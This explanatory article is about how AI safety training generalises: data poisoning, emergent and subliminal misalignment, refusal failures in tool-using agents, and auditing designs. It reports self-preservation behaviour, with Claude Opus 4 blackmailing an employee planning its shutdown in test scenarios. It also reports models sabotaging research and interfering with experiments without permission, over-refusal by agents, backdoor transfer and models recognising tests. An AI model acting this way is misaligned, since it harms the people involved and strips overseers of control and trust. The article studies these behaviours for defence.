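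The team also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. Smaller shares are not necessarily safe. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing in good data can hide the problem from standard tests. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

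In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat data. Even with 90% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

The same problem affects attempts to repair a model. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then on secure code for 35 more steps, which cut misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%. But when Dubiński and colleagues followed insecure code with as many as 10,000 examples of good chat responses, the model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave on prompts that resembled code. A near-zero score after repair may therefore mean only that the model now needs a cue to misbehave.

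Test prompts close to the training data seem to reveal the most misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training data in the base model's internal representations. The closer the prompt, the more "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness.

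Bad advice can cause misalignment without clean data, so clean data has a different role here than in the German experiment. Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic effect with a dataset of risky financial advice, and the clean examples mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The German experiment builds on an older result, subliminal learning, which Anthropic published in July 2025. Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, even though a reader could study every list without finding anything wrong.

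*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the effect on the student nearly disappeared.

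This account explains the main condition, that teacher and student generally have to start from the same model. Another model represents owls differently, so the same shift would not leave the same traces in the numbers it generates. The trait must also correspond to such a direction. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, four had directions that did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not learn a preference for any of those four. Training also needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

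It is less settled whether the effect depends on which parameters are trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model, but not when they trained all the model's parameters. But when Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's parameters on their German mixture, all nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, although six later lost the behaviour. Full training therefore doesn't reliably prevent transmission.

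The effect also depends on the prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, 50.4% of a student model's answers named wolves when the test used the same system prompt as training, compared with 12.9% with no system prompt and 8.9% originally. Demonstrations of subliminal learning also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

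These conditions are only partly reassuring. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can pass to a student model in this way, though the effect is sensitive to the setup. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a related attack that works even when the teacher and student are different models.

Developers often have a model write the responses in safety data. If that model is an unmodified copy of the one being trained, it has no extra trait to pass on. The risk of passing one on is greater if the copy has been given other instructions or trained further. For example, a developer might use an over-cautious variant to write harmless answers. Checking that none of the answers is a refusal might not be enough to keep the trained model from becoming over-cautious too. The animal and language experiments don't show whether over-refusal can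 spread this way.

### Which checks could catch each case?

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen of its content and still make a model misaligned, even when the harm doesn't depend on hidden traces in numbers.

The table compares reading with four other checks: training on the whole dataset, testing on unrelated prompts, comparing paired versions of the data, and monitoring the model's internals. The first two are best done together, because training reveals a problem only if the tests elicit it.

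| Case | Reading each example | Whole-dataset training and unrelated prompts | Paired ablation | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison that needs clean examples | Finds mislabelled digits but not the German lists | Works if the prompts include the trigger | Train with both groups, each alone and neither | A large shift when the trigger is present |
| Emergent misalignment | Finds bad answers if the reader knows the subject | Works best with some prompts that resemble the training data | Swap wrong answers for correct ones | Can change before behaviour does |
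| Subliminal learning | Finds nothing | Works if the tests cover the trait and match the training context | Have a teacher without the trait answer the same prompts | A shift in the direction of the trait |

The hardest part is finding an unknown trigger. An auditor could rank features by how strongly they separate the data sources, using the same log-odds calculation as for refused and answered prompts. "Michael" would rank near the top because it appears in every prompt from one source and none from the other. The auditor could then add each candidate to unrelated questions and check whether the answers change. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing sources, but have not tested this.

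Internal measurements can sometimes reveal a trait before it appears in any answer. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved two of their models in the direction that the German instruction produces. One, trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, had moved 100 units on prompts with Michael and 51 on others, although it gave no German answers at the end of training. The other, trained on the mixture, had moved 600 units on prompts with Michael. But the team knew to look for German, and an auditor usually won't know which trait to measure.

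For a more open-ended search, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One feature, which they linked to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Its increase was also among the 100 largest when they measured activity on the training data alone, without prompts designed to elicit misalignment. An auditor could read descriptions of 100 features, but finding out which of them affect a behaviour still required a test for that behaviour.

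## Does a distinction learned from the data hold in situations the data did not cover?

A model can pass every test built from the same kinds of prompt as its training data and still follow the wrong rule elsewhere. Suppose the training data and the test both consist of single messages from users, some of which ask for something harmful. The designers want the model to avoid causing harm, but it has learned only to write a refusal when a user asks for harm. If f(x) is the response that the intended rule requires to an input x, and g(x) is the response under the learned rule, the model's error rate on inputs from a distribution P is

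P(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

This is zero if the two rules agree on every input that P can produce. Adding test prompts from P makes the estimate more precise, but it can't reveal a disagreement that occurs only on other inputs.

The two rules can lead to different actions when the model works as an agent, using tools such as email or a file system, often over many steps. An agent tidying a company's accounts may discover that the tidying would hide a theft. Nobody has asked for anything harmful, so the learned rule doesn't apply. Small errors also accumulate over a long task. If each of 50 actions has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

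### Refusing in words, then acting

Refusals learned in chat often fail to carry over to tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found models refusing unsafe requests in text but going ahead when they could make a tool call. In some cases, this happened with up to 66% of the requests refused in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools still represent much of the information about whether a request is harmful, so failing to recognise harm doesn't seem to be the main cause. The models turn that information into refusals differently, and much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

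Training on text refusals sometimes reduces harmful tool calls. In a pilot experiment, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. Some models then made fewer harmful tool calls and kept making the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%. The experiment used only one training run per model, so these differences are tentative.

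*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) found that tool-using agents also sometimes abandon legitimate work because of warning language that the task does not support.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic encountered a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models. In 2025, researchers put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas where a harmful act would serve the model's goal. In one, an agent that reads a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short version of the research post described next.

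Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the misbehaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. The safety training might have rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered these situations, so that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They favour the third. Almost all of the safety data was ordinary chat without tools, and further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the first two explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if some of its training applied only to the Claude character.

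To close the gap, the team first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test. They sampled responses from Claude and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent avoided the harmful option. For a second version of the data, they added an instruction while generating the responses, then removed it before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. These responses were more likely to reason about ethics, while those in the first set had often ignored the harmful option.

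The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions after each kind of training, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. It also includes a set of advice conversations.

| Further training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, harmful option avoided | about 30 million | 15% |
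| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The advice data without its final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

The first two training sets both showed the agent avoiding the harmful option, so that alone can't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that including reasons in refusals reduced over-refusal. But the added instruction also called for openness and deference to people, so the agents in the second set may have acted differently in other ways, such as reporting the dilemma to a manager. A stricter comparison would keep every action the same and delete only the reasoning.

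### Advice instead of rehearsal

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. One user, who is responsible for a power grid's security, asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests giving automation more freedom where its actions are easy to reverse.

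Surprisingly, these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test, even though they contain no agent tempted to do harm. The advice setting alone can't explain this result. One copy of Claude drafted each response, and another rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, training reduced harmful actions only from 22% to 19%. The post describes no such rewrite for the test-like data, so better responses may account for part of the 28-fold advantage.

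The team also changed the data for reinforcement learning. They kept the users' harmful requests but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, though the tools were never useful for the task. Mixing these examples with the ordinary ones made the scores on the three tests improve faster. The team describes the effect as substantial in the post's introduction but as "small but significant" in the detailed account. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

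### Why rehearsing the test proves little

Training on near-copies of a test can teach a rule that covers only those near-copies. Suppose an auditor considers two rules equally likely: a general principle against harming people to reach a goal, and a narrow habit of declining whenever an email reveals a chance to blackmail or sabotage someone. Passing a test changes the odds between them by the factor

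P(pass | principle) / P(pass | habit).

If a model following either rule would pass the blackmail test 98% of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged, and the auditor learns nothing about which rule the model follows. In an unfamiliar setting, a model following the principle might pass 95% of the time and one following the habit 30%. A pass there would multiply the odds in favor of the principle by about 3.2, raising its probability from 50% to 76%.

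Anthropic's results fit this account. In experimental models, training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include those dilemmas. These two released models differ in many other ways, so the comparison between experimental models is stronger evidence.

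### What a preference for cream cheese leaves open

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, directly tested whether demonstrations determine what a model learns from them. A Model Spec, like a constitution, is a developer's description of how a model should behave. The team trained base models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The document training is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

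In their toy experiment, the demonstrations express preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or nothing beyond cheese. The team trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data alone therefore did not determine which value the models learned.

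Another possible explanation is that documents praising American values make a model more pro-American whether or not it also trains on the cheese data. Li and colleagues therefore included models trained on the documents but not on the cheese data, and these showed the intended values less strongly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models, training each with the documents, the cheese data, both, or neither. The table gives the interaction between the documents and the cheese data, calculated as in an ablation of two groups of examples. A positive value means the documents had more effect on models that also trained on the cheese data. Bold marks values whose 95% interval excludes zero.

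| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | **+0.043** |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

Seven of the twelve values are clearly or marginally positive, and none is clearly negative. A positive value does not necessarily mean that the cheese data made a model more pro-American. In OLMo, the cheese data lowered the pro-American score both with and without the pro-American documents, and the interaction is positive only because the score fell more without them. Baines and colleagues had one training run per model and had to reconstruct some of the materials, so their results weaken the original finding but do not overturn it.

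An auditor could use the same design to check whether a set of refusals fits more than one rule. The auditor would train one copy of a model on documents explaining that the refusals prevent harm, and another on documents explaining that they avoid unpleasant subjects, then train both on the same refusals and benign look-alikes. If only the second copy refused a nurse's question about overdoses, the safety data would be compatible with both rules.

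### From cheese to agents

Li and colleagues also applied midtraining to the dilemmas about self-preservation. They fine-tuned the models only on single exchanges with a user, then tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. With both the midtraining documents and fine-tuning, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%.

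Explaining the rules also helped. Some models trained on a bare list of rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the bare list, 12% when the team added more detailed rules, and 2% when they instead added explanations of similar length.

However, the effect of midtraining can be fragile. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that ignores price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and related background text, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where both rules pick the same crew. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the two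 versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking a model which rule it follows would not have revealed the change.

Contradictory examples therefore matter even when they are rare. If they make up 2% of the data, an auditor would have to read about 150 randomly chosen examples to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the demonstrations also transferred only partly. Baines and colleagues' demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it, while a smaller Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%.

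Other laboratories have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave well. The training helped on questions similar to the documents, but the benefit mostly disappeared on more realistic chat and agent tests. The documents described fictional scenarios instead of explaining a specification, and the experiment left out safety fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on chat demonstrations instilled traits that persisted in unfamiliar settings. Whether demonstrations are enough seems to depend on the model, the trait and the data.

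### Designing a held-out test

To find out which rule a model learned, an auditor should keep whole kinds of situation out of training, rather than a random selection of prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, for example, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. On 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, the model outscored one trained on standard data with the same computing power, and 14 of these gains were statistically significant. When they instead excluded health and science from the new data, scores on health tests still improved. This is a beneficial counterpart to emergent misalignment, where bad behaviour spreads from a narrow field.

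They also tested whether the conversations alone caused the improvement. Using the full set of topics, they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten tests, whereas rewarding the chosen traits produced gains on seven. The topics therefore can't explain the improvement. However, the traits were not held out, since honesty featured in both the training and some of the tests.

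For safety fine-tuning, an auditor should hold out harm categories, formats and settings, and write down what each candidate rule predicts before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor can easily explain away a failure as an unfair test. Suppose the training data consists of chat messages about burglary and fraud, with suitable look-alikes. The table gives predictions for four invented cases.

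| Held-out case | Avoid causing harm | Refuse on an alarming word | Refuse when a user asks for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New category: a mildly worded request for help tracking an ex-partner | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| New format: a request to kill a frozen process, with a tool for doing so | Act | Refuse | Act |
| New setting: an agent tidying accounts finds that this would hide a director's payments to a personal account | Stop | Continue | Continue |
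| The same setting: an agent archiving accounts finds a fraud case settled years ago | Continue | Stop | Continue |

Only the third case separates the intended rule from the one in the last column. The second and fourth cases test for over-refusal, which is easy to overlook with agents. The rates in *Teaching Claude Why* count only harmful actions, so a model that had become reluctant to decide anything would have scored well. An auditor should also vary the category, format and setting one at a time before combining them, because if a model fails a test where all three are new, the auditor can't tell which one caused the failure.

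Held-out material can leak into training through general data, preference data or pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this risk by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A test also stops being held out once developers use it to choose between datasets. The team compared many versions of their data on the same three tests, so the chosen version's score is probably somewhat inflated. Developers can avoid this problem by leaving a few settings untested until all their choices are final.

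### What a pass leaves open

The number of settings tested limits what an auditor can conclude when a model passes, however many prompts each setting contains. The formula for rare defects in a dataset applies here, with settings in place of examples. If a model passes in three settings drawn at random from those it will meet, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it would fail in at most 63% of them. With ten settings the bound falls to 26%, and with thirty to about 10%. In practice, auditors test the settings they can think of instead of a random sample, so even these bounds are optimistic.

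Claude's later record shows that a perfect score on one family of tests can leave other failures undetected. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then searched for new simulated settings in which leading models would misbehave. Several newer Claude models interfered with an AI laboratory's experiment without permission, although they told the team what they had done. In another scenario, models from several developers helped a company founder conceal a suspicious payment, while in some runs a model warned investors without the founder's knowledge. The researchers deliberately looked for failures, so these cases don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

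A model may also pass because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's researchers note that training on documents about AI safety could make a model better at noticing evaluations without changing how it behaves otherwise. Holding out categories and formats doesn't solve this if every held-out case still looks like a test. Testing in settings that closely copy ordinary work reduces the risk, but a model may still recognise a test without mentioning it.
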